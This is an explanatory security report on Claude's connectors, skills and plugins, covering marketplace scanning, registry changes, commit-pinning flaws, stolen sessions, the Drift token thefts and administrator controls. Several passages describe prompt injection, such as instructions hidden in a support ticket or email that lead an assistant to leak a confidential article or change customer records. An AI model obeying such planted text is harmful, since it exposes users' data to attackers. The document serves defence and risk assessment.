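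Anthropic now claims less for its Verified label than it used to. In an earlier version of *Connector verification*, Anthropic said it had reviewed these connectors "for quality and security". It now mentions quality and compatibility instead, and adds that verification "isn't a security audit". The new wording is more accurate, but users who see a checkmark beside a connector's name may well assume that Anthropic has reviewed the connector for security.

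Anthropic examines plugins more closely because the developer submits the files. After scanning a new version, Anthropic passes it, holds it for a human reviewer or refuses it, sometimes with a reason such as "Sends data to an undisclosed destination". If a new version of a published plugin fails the security scan, later versions also have to wait until a reviewer clears the plugin, so developers can't keep making small changes until one passes the scan.

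This scan now also covers new local servers, because Anthropic no longer accepts them into the directory as desktop extensions and developers have to include them in plugins instead. This is an improvement, since a local server can do more damage on a laptop than most other extensions.

OpenAI asks developers for more proof of identity than Anthropic does. It requires a verified personal or business identity for every plugin and, if the plugin uses an MCP server, proof that the developer controls the server's domain. Anthropic's directory doesn't require proof of domain ownership, although the open MCP Registry does. Verifying identities would make it harder to imitate other companies, as one attacker did with 85 malicious skills, but it doesn't make code safe.

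### Scanning for Enterprise customers

Employees also add skills and plugins that never went through the directory, for example from GitHub. In August 2026 Anthropic began scanning these for customers on its Enterprise plan. The scan is on by default for organisations that hadn't chosen a setting before 2 October, according to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*.

When someone uploads or edits a skill or plugin from outside the company, Claude reads it and returns a pass, a warning or a fail, usually within two minutes. Employees can use a skill with a warning once they acknowledge a caution banner. A fail blocks the skill unless someone with the right permission selects "Allow anyway". Selecting it removes the banner for everyone with access to that version, so colleagues may not know that the skill failed.

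Anthropic lists several things that it doesn't scan:

- MCP servers;
- skills that arrive through an MCP server;
- skills and plugins that were in the organisation before it switched scanning on;
- skills that users create with Claude;
- anything in organisations that manage their own encryption keys, have Anthropic retain no data, or use Claude in a configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

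The last exclusion means that many hospitals, which hold some of the most sensitive data, don't get the scan. The exclusion of skills from MCP servers makes little difference yet, because Enterprise plans don't have Skills over MCP and other plans don't have the scan. If Enterprise plans get Skills over MCP and the exclusion remains, Anthropic will scan a skill that an employee uploads as a file but not the same skill delivered through a connector.

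Anthropic says the scan works in Claude, Cowork and Enterprise plugin marketplaces. It probably doesn't cover developers who copy skills from GitHub directly into Claude Code, although the fake "improved" skills of late 2026 targeted those developers.

The scan also looks only for skills and plugins built to misuse their access. Anthropic warns that the scan won't catch a skill that does something unintended without being malicious, so a skill that passes may still contain the programming mistakes described earlier. Anthropic's help page gives no figures for how many malicious skills the scan misses or how many harmless ones it blocks.

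### The complaint from smaller companies

In Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), Priscilla Li argues that every paying company should get the malware scan. Anthropic sells its Team plan to groups of 2 to 150, but its Enterprise plan has a minimum of 20 seats, so a ten-person company would have to pay for twice as many seats as it needs to get it. Li compares this to the "SSO tax", the practice of charging extra for single sign-on, which lets a company manage its employees' logins in one place. She adds that Team plan administrators can't open the files of skills their employees create and have no audit logs showing which skills ran. The article includes no reply from Anthropic.

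The developer portal's scan protects anyone who installs a plugin from the directory, whatever they pay, so Li overstates the problem when she writes that Anthropic checks add-ons for malware only if a company has an Enterprise plan. But her criticism is fair for skills from elsewhere, and a small company is less likely to employ someone who can recognise malware in a script. Cost might be one reason for the restriction, because Claude has to read every upload. The cost can't be very high, though, since Anthropic doesn't charge Enterprise customers extra for the scans.

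### Why three scanners disagreed

ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, offers better evidence on how well scanning works, because it runs several scanners on the same skills. Its growth also explains why a registry would want to automate reviews. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 33,399 skills there in March and 65,175 in June, 91 days later. Of the skills listed in June, 26,229 had appeared in March alone, or about 850 a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them as they arrived would have taken 18 people working eight hours a day with no days off. Growth has since slowed. Users haven't done the reviewing either, as 78% of the skills had no stars and no comments.

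ClawHub's scanners include VirusTotal, which combines the results of dozens of antivirus programs, and a static analysis tool, which searches code and text for suspicious patterns. Another scanner uses a language model. Xiong and Zhang found that the three scanners disagreed about 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills for which all three returned a result.

The scanners agreed on the other 62%, but almost always that nothing was wrong. Of the 24,148 skills that at least one scanner flagged, all three flagged only 446, or 1.8%.

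*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scanners examine different things. The study covered 67,453 skills from the end of May and used SkillSpector as the language-model scanner. The last two columns of the table show how many skills each scanner flagged among those that ClawHub's own automated review judged suspicious or malicious.

| Scanner | What it examines | What it tends to miss | All skills flagged | Of 25,504 "suspicious" | Of 206 "malicious" |
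|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files and web addresses, for known malware | Excessive permissions and undisclosed behaviour | 7.7% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Patterns in code and text | The purpose of the skill | 6.6% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared abilities | Known malware and what happens when the skill runs | 48.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

VirusTotal might detect the malicious calculator skill from the previous section, which includes a script for remote control, but detecting that section's email skill with the hidden recipient would require a scanner like SkillSpector.

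The scanners also flag skills for different reasons. SkillSpector often flags a skill because it could do a lot of damage, not because anyone seems to be misusing it. About a third of the skills that ClawHub judged clean had a SkillSpector warning. One of them, which openly copies the user's meeting notes to local files, got a SkillSpector score of 100, compared with an average of 22 for clean skills. Both the clean verdict and the high score seem reasonable.

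Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, so they have an interest in calling the disagreement a division of labour rather than a failure. Their table supports much of that account. However, a language model also produced ClawHub's verdicts, based partly on the scanners' results. SkillSpector's apparent success with suspicious skills may therefore be partly due to two language models making similar judgments.

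### What a pass is worth

If the scanners complement each other, a skill that passes all of them should be fairly safe. Xiong and Zhang had two people with security experience judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers decided whether each skill raised a clear concern that a person should look into, which is a much broader standard than malice.

About 24% of the skills that none of the three scanners flagged still deserved a closer look. The rates in Xiong and Zhang's paper imply that about 39% of all the skills studied did. Passing all three scanners therefore made a problem less likely, but it didn't show that a skill was safe.

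The language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers flagged, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. By the same calculation, treating a skill as suspicious whenever any of the three flags it would catch only about 65%, because the other two missed most of what the language model missed. It would also raise the share of acceptable skills wrongly flagged from 19% to 31%.

This is evidence against the layered scanning that Koc and colleagues recommend, at least for concerns such as undisclosed behaviour. The case for layering is stronger for outright malware. A registry that relied on SkillSpector alone would have received no warning about 192 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 150. No scanner flagged another 50 of the 206, which ClawHub's review judged malicious on other grounds, such as where they came from.

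The 180 skills in the human review came from a pool of 276, less than half a percent of the 61,990 on ClawHub. The pool was small because the researchers needed skills whose files exactly matched an archive from March. It excludes skills added or updated since then, so the 24% isn't a reliable estimate for the whole registry.

The two papers still show that "passed" means little unless you know which scanner was used and what it checked for. The fake skill on skills.sh, for example, had passed three audits. Anthropic's Enterprise scan also uses a language model, but it checks only for malice, and nobody has published a comparable test of it.

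### Choosing which extensions to check again

Approval of an extension applies only to the version that someone examined. Anthropic promises "both initial and ongoing reviews" in its policy, though Novaknown points out that under the directory's terms it "is not obligated to monitor" listings. A marketplace that can't recheck everything might sensibly start with the extensions that have changed most.

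Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tested this idea on the open MCP Registry, using 120 snapshots from 89 days between April and July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers in that time. Bharti ranked the servers by how often they changed in the first part of the period, selected the top 5%, and looked at which servers' descriptions changed afterwards.

The top 5% of Bharti's ranking included about 20% of the servers it covered whose descriptions later changed. A random 5% would have included about 5% of them, so past changes help predict later ones. But the top 5% still missed most of these servers, and it included only about 10% of all the servers that changed, because many joined the registry after Bharti made the ranking.

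The ranking fails because most servers have no past rewrites to rank them by. Servers that had already rewritten a description were nearly five times as likely as others to rewrite one later, but only about 5% of servers had ever done it. Once a reviewer has checked those, the ranking can't help them choose which servers to check next. New servers are also the most likely to change, and a ranking based on history can't include them.

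Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description, a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does. The marketplace would recheck a server as soon as its hash changed, which by July would have meant about 39 checks a day. Regular sweeps of the whole registry would catch anything this missed. A weekly sweep would require about 2,700 checks a day, which is too many for people but manageable for a scanner.

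Anthropic's portal already does something similar for plugins by scanning each new version, but not for remote connectors. PromptArmor tracked the tool lists of 2,517 connectors from outside, so Anthropic could presumably do the same and review a connector whenever its tools change.

Even an automatic scanner's results can be out of date. Bharti compared a working scanner's database with the registry and found that 747 of 18,543 results (4%) referred to descriptions that were no longer current. About half of these results were already outdated when the scanner produced them, because it was using an old copy of the registry.

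The study covers only the registry's own description of each server, which can't exceed 100 characters. An operator could add a tool for deleting files without changing that description.

### A registry that doesn't record tools

In August 2026 the registry had 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all of them and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. A security team that compares two versions in the registry therefore can't tell whether the newer one added a tool that sends email. The team would have to get the tool list from the server itself.

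Kraishan also found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one version had changed "silently". That count includes any server whose developer rewrote its description but kept its name, so the figure sounds worse than it is. About 21% of all servers had changed something they advertise, counting every kind of change. In Bharti's data, about 25% had changed.

The 370 servers that moved to a different internet host are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but users can't tell from the registry whether a company changed its hosting provider or an attacker took over the listing. Claude's directory handles this better, since existing users stay on the old address until they reconnect.

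Kraishan's scan of the code for 14,353 servers also produced many false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, and only 56% were genuine. The scanner was right in 39 of 42 cases where it reported a dependency without an exact version, but in only 7 of 42 where it reported a command injection. After correcting for these errors, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of servers have a serious weakness, rather than the 11.1% the scanner reported.

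The corrected rate for command injection is about 0.2%, compared with the 43% figure from 2025 that people still quote. The scan also found no hidden instructions in any server's tool descriptions, though researchers have focused heavily on that attack. Both results are minimums, because the scanner looked for known patterns and would miss anything well disguised.

Popularity is a poor substitute for checking. Kraishan found no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of findings, though popular servers did slightly better than others of the same size and age. Claude's directory ranks entries by usage, so the connectors at the top are not necessarily the safest.

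### Pinning and Plugin4Shell

A marketplace can use pinning to prevent unreviewed changes to extensions that run on the user's own machine. A plugin's code usually comes from a repository, where each saved state, called a commit, has its own 40-character hash. The marketplace's entry lists one commit's hash, and the user's agent should install only that commit, even if the developer later publishes something different.

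In May 2026 AIR Security, the company that later disclosed the campaign of fake skills, found that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI didn't properly enforce the pinning of plugins to a specific commit. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describes how these coding agents requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the pin seemed to be working.

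The fix is for the agent to verify the commit it receives. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, released in June, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. When AIR published its findings in September, it knew of no fix for Copilot. Google had decided not to patch Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program for most users.

Digital Matters points out that Anthropic's release notes for 2.1.179 didn't mention the fix. A company that reads release notes to decide how urgently to update would have had no reason to hurry.

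Pinning stops an extension from changing, but it doesn't protect users if the pinned version is already bad. It also doesn't help with the next update, when the user has to trust the developer again. Red Hat (2026) describes that trust as extending to the developer's "entire release pipeline", because an attacker who gets into any part of it can reach every machine that installs or updates the plugin.

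### Signing

A digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. The publisher creates the signature with a secret key, and the user's software checks it before installation. In the Cursor attack, somebody changed Anthropic's extension after publication, so a check of Anthropic's signature should have exposed the altered copy, unless the attacker also had the key.

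Signing would not stop a developer who is malicious from the start, and users can trust a signature too much. The Notepad++ updater in the fake Claude skills, for example, had a genuine signature. Koc and colleagues list signing for ClawHub's skills as a proposal that nobody had yet implemented, and Novaknown reports that Claude's skills and plugins have no signing either.

Neither technique controls the program behind a remote connector. At most, an agent could pin the connector's tool list and ask the user about any change.

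### Older marketplaces

Microsoft's marketplace for its VS Code editor combines several of these protections, free for all users. According to Novaknown, Microsoft scans every extension for malware and signs it, and when Microsoft blocks an extension, the editor removes it from users' machines. Anthropic is less definite about removing plugins listed in Claude's directory. It says that if a developer delists a plugin, people who installed it stop getting updates and their copy "may be removed".

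Removing extensions after publication matters because reviewers miss some that break the rules, even in mature marketplaces. Koc and colleagues cite research on browser extensions which found that many rule-breaking extensions resembled ones reviewers had already caught, and that some stayed available after being discovered.

Skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa are a closer parallel to Claude's connectors. Lentzsch and colleagues studied more than 90,000 of them and found weak vetting and incomplete disclosure of permissions, according to a summary by Koc and colleagues. Developers could choose almost any name for a skill, and other researchers showed that Alexa could mishear a request and open an attacker's skill with a similar-sounding name. Developers could also change the program behind a skill after Amazon had approved it, as the operators of remote connectors can today.

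## What does a stolen account or token open once services are connected?

Marketplace checks can make extensions safer, but they don't stop a thief who signs in as the user. The thief can use the extensions the user already trusts, without a malicious skill or hidden instruction.

Before connectors, someone who got into a Claude account could use up its subscription and read its conversations, which can include details about the user's health or their employer's plans. A connected account also gives standing access to other services. According to Anthropic, Claude can use Google's connectors to search and send mail, delete calendar events, and share files or move them to the trash. In late August 2026, Anthropic told some users that criminals had been using their accounts.

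### The stolen sessions of August 2026

The affected users' computers had infostealers, programs that copy passwords and login data. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, explains why two-factor login didn't protect them. After someone logs in, the site gives their browser a session cookie that keeps them signed in. The site treats anyone who presents a copy of that cookie as the same user and doesn't ask for the second factor again.

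Anthropic said it had no reason to believe that the malware came through Claude. One affected user traced the infection to a pirated game. The malware included Vidar and Lumma on Windows and Atomic Stealer on a small number of Macs. The ClawHub campaign had spread Atomic Stealer through skills, so a malicious skill could lead to this kind of theft, although Anthropic doesn't link that campaign to these infections.

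Kovacs's *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections* reports that Anthropic believes someone picked the Claude sessions out of a larger collection of stolen data. The thief used them to run up usage. Some users saw their limits refill and then drain while they weren't using Claude.

Anthropic signed the affected users out, which ended the stolen sessions. It also removed their saved payment methods and refunded the charges it identified as unauthorised. It advised users to remove the malware first, then set a new password and turn on two-factor login for the email account they use for Claude. The order matters because an infostealer still on the computer could copy the new session too.

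Neither Zorz nor Kovacs says how many people this affected or reports that the thief read anyone's mail through a connector. The thief seems to have wanted free use of Claude, but the same sessions could have given access to much more.

### From a Claude session into a company's Google account

Some of the company's data may already be in the conversations. When a Google connector retrieves data, Anthropic keeps it with the chat until the user deletes the chat. If a user loses access to a document in Google Drive, Claude removes the preview but keeps the conversation history. A thief could therefore find passages from a file that the user can no longer open.

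A thief could also ask Claude for new material. Claude already has Google's permission to act for the user, so the thief wouldn't need the user's Google password or second factor. Approval prompts wouldn't stop the thief, because they go to whoever is using the account, as in the Dispatch flaw.

The session gives only limited access. Claude can reach only the Google account the user connected, and it can't read the contents of Gmail attachments through the connector. The pane for editing Google files beside the chat needs a separate Google sign-in, though Claude could presumably still read and change those files without the pane. A company may also have blocked some tools.

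The infostealer probably copied the victim's Google cookies too. If so, the thief could open Gmail directly, and the Claude session would add little. The session would matter more if the victim used Claude on a home computer but opened work mail only on an office laptop. The home computer might then not be signed in to the work Google account, but the thief could still reach that account through the Claude session. Signing out of Google wouldn't end the Claude session.

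### Can administrators see and revoke the grants?

Administrators can limit this risk for company Google accounts because they can see and revoke these grants, despite occasional claims that they can't. Google gives them a list of the outside apps that have accessed the organisation's data, with the number of users and the scopes for each. They can block an app completely. If they restrict a service such as Gmail, apps that they haven't approved stop working and Google revokes those apps' tokens.

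Administrators can also see who gave the permission in a log, described in Google's *OAuth log events*, that records the user, application and scopes for each grant. To revoke one user's grant, an administrator can delete all the tokens that user has issued to the application, according to Google's *Method*, a reference page for programmers. 1Password's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace* points out that the user can grant the permission again unless the administrator also blocks the app.

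Anthropic's instructions support this by telling users what to do if they see a message that their institution's administrator "needs to review Claude for Google Drive". That message could not appear if administrators had no control.

Still, there are some good reasons to worry:

- By default, Google lets users connect any outside app, so a company may have many grants that nobody has looked at.
- Details of an app typically take 24 to 48 hours to appear in the administrator's list.
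- Only some of Google's more expensive editions log individual requests made with a token. On the others, an administrator can see that an employee connected Claude but not what Claude then did.

A stolen Claude session is also hard to spot in a list of grants. The thief uses a permission that the employee gave months earlier, so the list doesn't change. A log of individual requests would help only if the requests were unusual, for example in their volume.

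If the employee connected a work mailbox to a personal Claude account, the company can revoke Claude's access through Google but presumably can't sign the thief out of Claude. If both accounts are personal, the company controls neither, even if the employee has copied work files into them.

### The Drift thefts

A stolen session gives access to one person's account, but a supplier that holds tokens for many customers can have them all stolen at once. This happened in August 2025 to Salesloft, a sales software company that owned an AI chat product called Drift. Customers had connected Drift to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

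*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of how an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce customers. The theft began on 8 August or earlier and continued until at least 18 August. The attacker queried records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Google believes the attacker was mainly after these credentials. A company could lose more than its customer list this way, because a password in an old support case might give the attacker access to a different system.

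Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, which is not a count of confirmed thefts. Google's own report on the attack gives no figure for how many the attacker reached.

The attack used genuine tokens, and customers had connected Drift on purpose, so it didn't depend on a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens (an application uses refresh tokens to get new access tokens without asking the user again). Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace.

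Salesloft initially indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. But on 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens almost three weeks after the attacker used them, and switched the integration off. It then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

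The damage to Google accounts stayed small partly because each user had granted access only to their own account, so the attacker could not move from one connected mailbox to the rest of a company's mail.

Anthropic also holds connector tokens for its users, and a connector's operator may hold tokens for further services. The Claude thefts of August 2026 came from users' own computers, so they don't show how well Anthropic protects its stored tokens. But they had the same effect on a smaller scale, since the services involved could not immediately distinguish the thief from the customer.

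### Connectors that pass data to a second AI

Each company that handles the data is another place where someone could steal it, and users may not know how many there are. PromptArmor, a monitoring firm, reviewed 487 Claude connectors for *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* and judged that 189 of them (39%) contained tools that use a second AI service. In one of the firm's examples, Claude calls Zoom's tool for searching meetings, and the search goes to Zoom, which may pass it to any of twelve other companies that process data for Zoom's AI features.

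PromptArmor went through the connectors' 7,517 tools and assessed how likely each was to send requests to another AI service. It flagged 386, which it sorted by function:

| What the tool does | Tools flagged |
|---|---|
| Generates text, images or other media | 109 |
| Searches by meaning | 85 |
| Summarises or answers questions | 81 |
| Recommends or ranks | 37 |
| Transcribes speech | 25 |
| Extracts information from documents | 24 |
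| Uses a specialised model | 10 |
| Other | 15 |

PromptArmor doesn't explain its criteria or report any observed traffic, so its figure is a judgement about what the tools probably do. It writes in the title that the connectors "call" external AI, but in the text that they "may", "appear to" or are "highly likely" to do so. PromptArmor sells monitoring, so it benefits from the strongest version of the claim.

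Some of the judgements seem safe. Box, a file storage service, offers a tool called "AI QA Single File", which almost certainly uses AI to answer questions about a file. Tools that rank results are harder to judge, because ranking doesn't always need a language model. A vendor may also run its own model on its own servers, which would still be a second AI but wouldn't send the data to another company.

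The 39% also overstates how common the practice is for a single request. About 5% of all tools were flagged, or roughly two per flagged connector. Only one of Zoom's five tools was flagged. But in 54 connectors at least half the tools were flagged, and people may use a search tool far more often than the connector's other tools.

A company that keeps its recordings with Zoom may have a contract that accepts Zoom's use of AI. Claude adds a risk when its search query includes data from another service, such as a client's name from an email. Rehberger's test of ChatGPT showed that an assistant can put one service's confidential data into a query to another. PromptArmor warns that the second AI provider might keep the data, train on it or process it in a country that the company hasn't approved, and that the vendor could switch models without telling anyone.

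Users may also misunderstand what happens to their data in Claude. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models on data from the Gmail, Drive and Calendar connectors. But if someone on a consumer plan has allowed training on their chats, Anthropic may train on email text they paste into a chat and on Claude's answers that include details from an email. Deleting the chat deletes the connector data Anthropic keeps with it, but presumably not a copy that an outside service has made.

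### Should an agent have its own identity?

A stolen session is very useful to an attacker because Claude's connectors normally act as the user. An article published by the Cloud Security Alliance criticizes this design in browser agents, which have no credentials of their own and take on the user's authority over email, cloud systems and source code at once. An agent with its own account could start with no access and receive only the folders it needs. A company could also disable that account without locking the employee out, and the company's logs would show which actions the agent took.

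Inherited permissions prevent the agent from showing people things they aren't allowed to see. Suppose a company gives Claude its own account with access to the salary files to help the finance department. If other employees can also ask Claude questions, the company needs another way to keep the salaries from them. With inherited permissions, Google refuses the request when the employee asking has no access. The company also doesn't have to maintain a second set of permissions that could go out of date.

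Anthropic uses both designs in Claude Tag, which lets people work with Claude in shared channels. A member can let Claude use the member's own Google connector for that member's tasks, or an administrator can give Claude what Anthropic calls a "dedicated non-human identity in Google with auditable access". If the administrator signs in with a Google account instead, Claude can reach whatever that account can access, so Anthropic tells administrators to share the relevant folders and calendars with that account first.

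A separate identity for Claude doesn't necessarily have narrow access. For Claude to use Google Workspace data through the non-human identity, Google requires domain-wide delegation, which lets a program act for users across the whole organisation within the scopes an administrator lists. A thief who stole the key to that identity could reach many more people's data than a thief with one employee's Claude session. Unless the administrator narrows it, the first credential added for a service this way works in every workspace and channel as soon as the administrator saves it.

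The better choice depends on the task. An assistant that writes a weekly report from one shared folder should probably have its own account with access to that folder. An assistant that answers someone's mail has to read their mailbox whichever identity it uses, so a separate identity wouldn't much reduce what a thief could read, though it would make the assistant's actions easier to trace and stop. Anthropic expects that the answer may be "a blend of the two". According to Anthropic, each session in Cowork's local virtual machine got a token with reduced permissions, which Anthropic could revoke without revoking the user's own.

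Companies can also keep the user's permissions but manage them centrally. In June 2026, Okta (2026), which sells login management, announced a beta that lets companies use its system to secure Claude's access to seven services, including Asana and Figma but none of Google's.

Shorter access would help under either design. 1Password's integration with Claude lets the agent sign in to websites for one session at a time, after the user approves with a fingerprint or similar check, and leaves no standing access afterward (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A thief with only a copied Claude cookie presumably couldn't pass that check. But someone has to be there to approve each session, so the method wouldn't suit an assistant that sorts mail overnight.

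Google now logs whether an AI agent performed an action and whether a user approved it. So far, the field that identifies the agent's product works only for Google's Workspace Studio. Even if Google extends that field to Claude, the log could record an approval without showing whether it came from the employee or a thief.

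## What can users and organisations do, and who is responsible?

If a log can't show who approved an action, that is a good reason to decide in advance which actions Claude may take at all. Anthropic provides settings for this, which are much more extensive on business plans than on individual plans.

### What each plan lets people control

On an individual plan, users decide which services to connect and which tools Claude may use. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner (the administrator with the most authority) has to enable a connector before anyone can use it. The owner also sets each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". According to Anthropic, these settings apply to the whole organisation and members can't override them. An owner can make a connector read-only by blocking all its write and delete tools.

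| What the customer can control | Individual plans | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | User chooses | Owner enables each one | Same, with limits by role |
| Tools | User sets each one | Owner sets each one for everybody | Same, with stricter settings for some roles |
| Plugins | User chooses | Private marketplace, with automatic installation | Same |
| Local servers and desktop extensions | User chooses | Company can disable them on devices it manages | Same |
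| Signing in to connectors | Separately for each service | Can go through the company's login system | Same |
| Work services connected to outside Claude accounts | Not applicable | No control in Claude | Owner can block them |
| Activity records | User's own chats | Export of Cowork activity | Export and audit logs |

An employee might connect a work mailbox to a personal Claude account, where the company's settings don't apply. Owners on the Enterprise plan can prevent this for services on domains the company has verified as its own. A company on the Team plan could block Claude in Google's settings, but that would presumably also block the Claude accounts it pays for.

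Anthropic says administrators can use central sign-on to choose which groups of employees get which connectors, and that organisations can require a trusted device and a recent sign-in for Cowork's cloud sessions. These sign-in requirements should make a stolen session cookie harder to use from a thief's computer, though Anthropic describes them only for those sessions.

### Which settings depend on the employee

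The "Blocked" setting works whatever the employee or Claude does, because Anthropic's software rejects the call. The "Needs approval" setting always forces a pause, even in auto mode, but employees may approve the call without reading the prompt. In Cowork, administrators can also prevent employees from giving a tool permanent approval.

Other protections rely entirely on employees, who decide whether to accept the permissions on a sign-in page and whether to switch off connectors that a conversation doesn't need.

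An owner can also misjudge what the settings do. On Enterprise plans, role limits apply only to members whose role is set to "Custom", so owners who test a connector from their own account may not see what their colleagues see.

Companies can use managed settings in Claude Code. Novaknown describes one that stops skills from running shell commands and another that limits which marketplaces developers can install plugins from. The second presumably doesn't stop a developer from copying a skill's folder by hand.

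Novaknown also argues that a company on the Team plan can enforce only a switch that stops employees from creating skills. This is too strong even for skills, given the Claude Code settings Novaknown itself recommends, and it isn't true of connectors. Novaknown also complains that Team plans have no audit logs, though Team administrators can export records of Cowork activity through OpenTelemetry, a standard format for monitoring data. A small company may have nobody to set up the export and read the results.

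### A ten-person firm

Suppose a ten-person firm wants Claude to read emails from customers in Gmail and update its sales records in HubSpot, a customer database. The firm is on the Team plan because Enterprise requires at least 20 seats.

The firm could install the Claude for Small Business plugin, which Scripps AI Enablement recommends for these connectors. A single switch installs it, with 15 prebuilt workflows. But the plugin also bundles connectors for PayPal, DocuSign and other services that this job doesn't need, so the firm would do better to enable just Gmail and HubSpot. The owner may have to connect both services first to see their tools. The names of the tools may differ, but sensible settings would be:

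| Tools | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail: search and read | Always allow | Claude needs the customers' messages |
| Gmail: send, draft, forward, delete | Blocked | Employees can do this themselves |
| HubSpot: search and read | Always allow | Claude has to find the right customer |
| HubSpot: create or update a record | Needs approval | An employee can compare the change with the email |
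| HubSpot: delete records, contact customers | Blocked | The job doesn't require it |

Blocking Gmail's sending tools is the most important of these choices. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* gives the example of an assistant that can read a company's internal articles and reply to support tickets. A customer could hide instructions in a ticket and get a confidential article in the reply. Egbon's *Claude Can Help Manage Your Email Inbox* (2026) advises against letting Claude send email without approval, and this firm doesn't need Claude to send any.

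HubSpot can also bring in outside text because, as PromptArmor points out, customer databases contain text that strangers typed into web forms. The firm therefore has two connectors that read outside text and two write tools, which makes four pairs by the earlier count. All four end in a change to HubSpot that an employee has to approve.

Claude's other abilities can undo this work. PromptArmor notes that built-in web search can both bring in outside text and let data out. The firm should keep web search and Claude in Chrome out of these conversations.

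An employee could separate reading from writing more strictly by using two conversations. In the first, the employee switches on only Gmail, and Claude lists the changes it proposes. The employee checks the list and copies it into a second conversation with only HubSpot switched on. Instructions hidden in an email then can't reach the HubSpot conversation unless the list includes them. If it does, they arrive as pasted text, which Opus 5.5 handles worse than earlier models did. The employee also has to set the switches correctly every time.

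That is probably too much trouble for most small firms. Asking Claude to list all its changes before making any takes less effort and may still help, because Claude Code users reject whole plans far more often than single actions.

Some risk remains under either arrangement. A planted instruction could make Claude propose replacing a customer's phone number with a fraudster's, and the employee might approve it. Someone who handles 50 customer emails a day could see 50 approval prompts, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment were much less likely to refuse a dangerous command after that many. If HubSpot is set up to email customers when their records change, an approved update could also trigger an email, even though Claude can't send one.

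Claude can also search the whole mailbox of anyone who connects Gmail, including contracts and legal correspondence. Only people who handle sales should connect theirs, but on the Team plan the firm may have to rely on everyone else not to connect their own.

The firm gives up a good deal of convenience. Employees send every reply themselves and approve every update, so Claude can't do the work overnight. The director can't let Claude send mail from her account alone, because the Team plan has one setting per tool for everybody. Enterprise roles would allow that exception, but the owner would have to permit sending for the whole organisation and then restrict it for other people's roles, since Anthropic says roles can narrow the organisation's settings but not widen them.

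### What official guidance recommends

The strictest official advice is that the firm shouldn't give Claude this job. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Customers' email is hard to describe as non-sensitive. Taken literally, the advice would exclude much of what people use connectors for.

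The six agencies wrote for government and critical infrastructure as well as industry, and the rule makes more sense for a power company than for a small sales team. Their other advice is easier to apply. They recommend first considering simpler ways to handle repetitive work, then giving an agent the least access its task requires and widening that access in stages. One of their examples of excessive permission is an email assistant with write access to any inbox. They also advise that an agent stop and ask when it is uncertain.

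Two of their recommendations are awkward for Claude's customers to apply. The first is that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. An owner who marks a tool "Needs approval" has done this. Auto mode is harder to classify, because a second model makes the decision under rules that Anthropic wrote. The second recommendation is to keep a list of approved tools and versions and check them regularly. A customer can approve a remote connector's tools but can't hold the connector to one version.

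In July the Australian Signals Directorate repeated the advice on limiting agents, monitoring them and being able to interrupt them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the narrower problem of how to identify agents and control what they may access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project on agents inside companies, including ones that manage calendars, and lists MCP and OAuth among the standards the project might use. The paper consists mostly of questions, including how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need.

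NIST's *Back to the Future* goes further and criticises habits that are already common:

- people give agents their own passwords;
- agents carry keys that stay valid for a long time;
- permissions are broader than the task;
- agents on a user's computer run with all of that user's access;
- people approve so many requests that they stop reading them.

Claude's OAuth connectors avoid the first habit, but a custom connector with a shared key is closer to what NIST warns against.

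NIST's concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In September NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens, the kind of key that was stolen from Drift, and a post on design principles followed in October (Booth, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*). The project has not yet produced its planned practical guide, and its page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still has a request for comments ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI).

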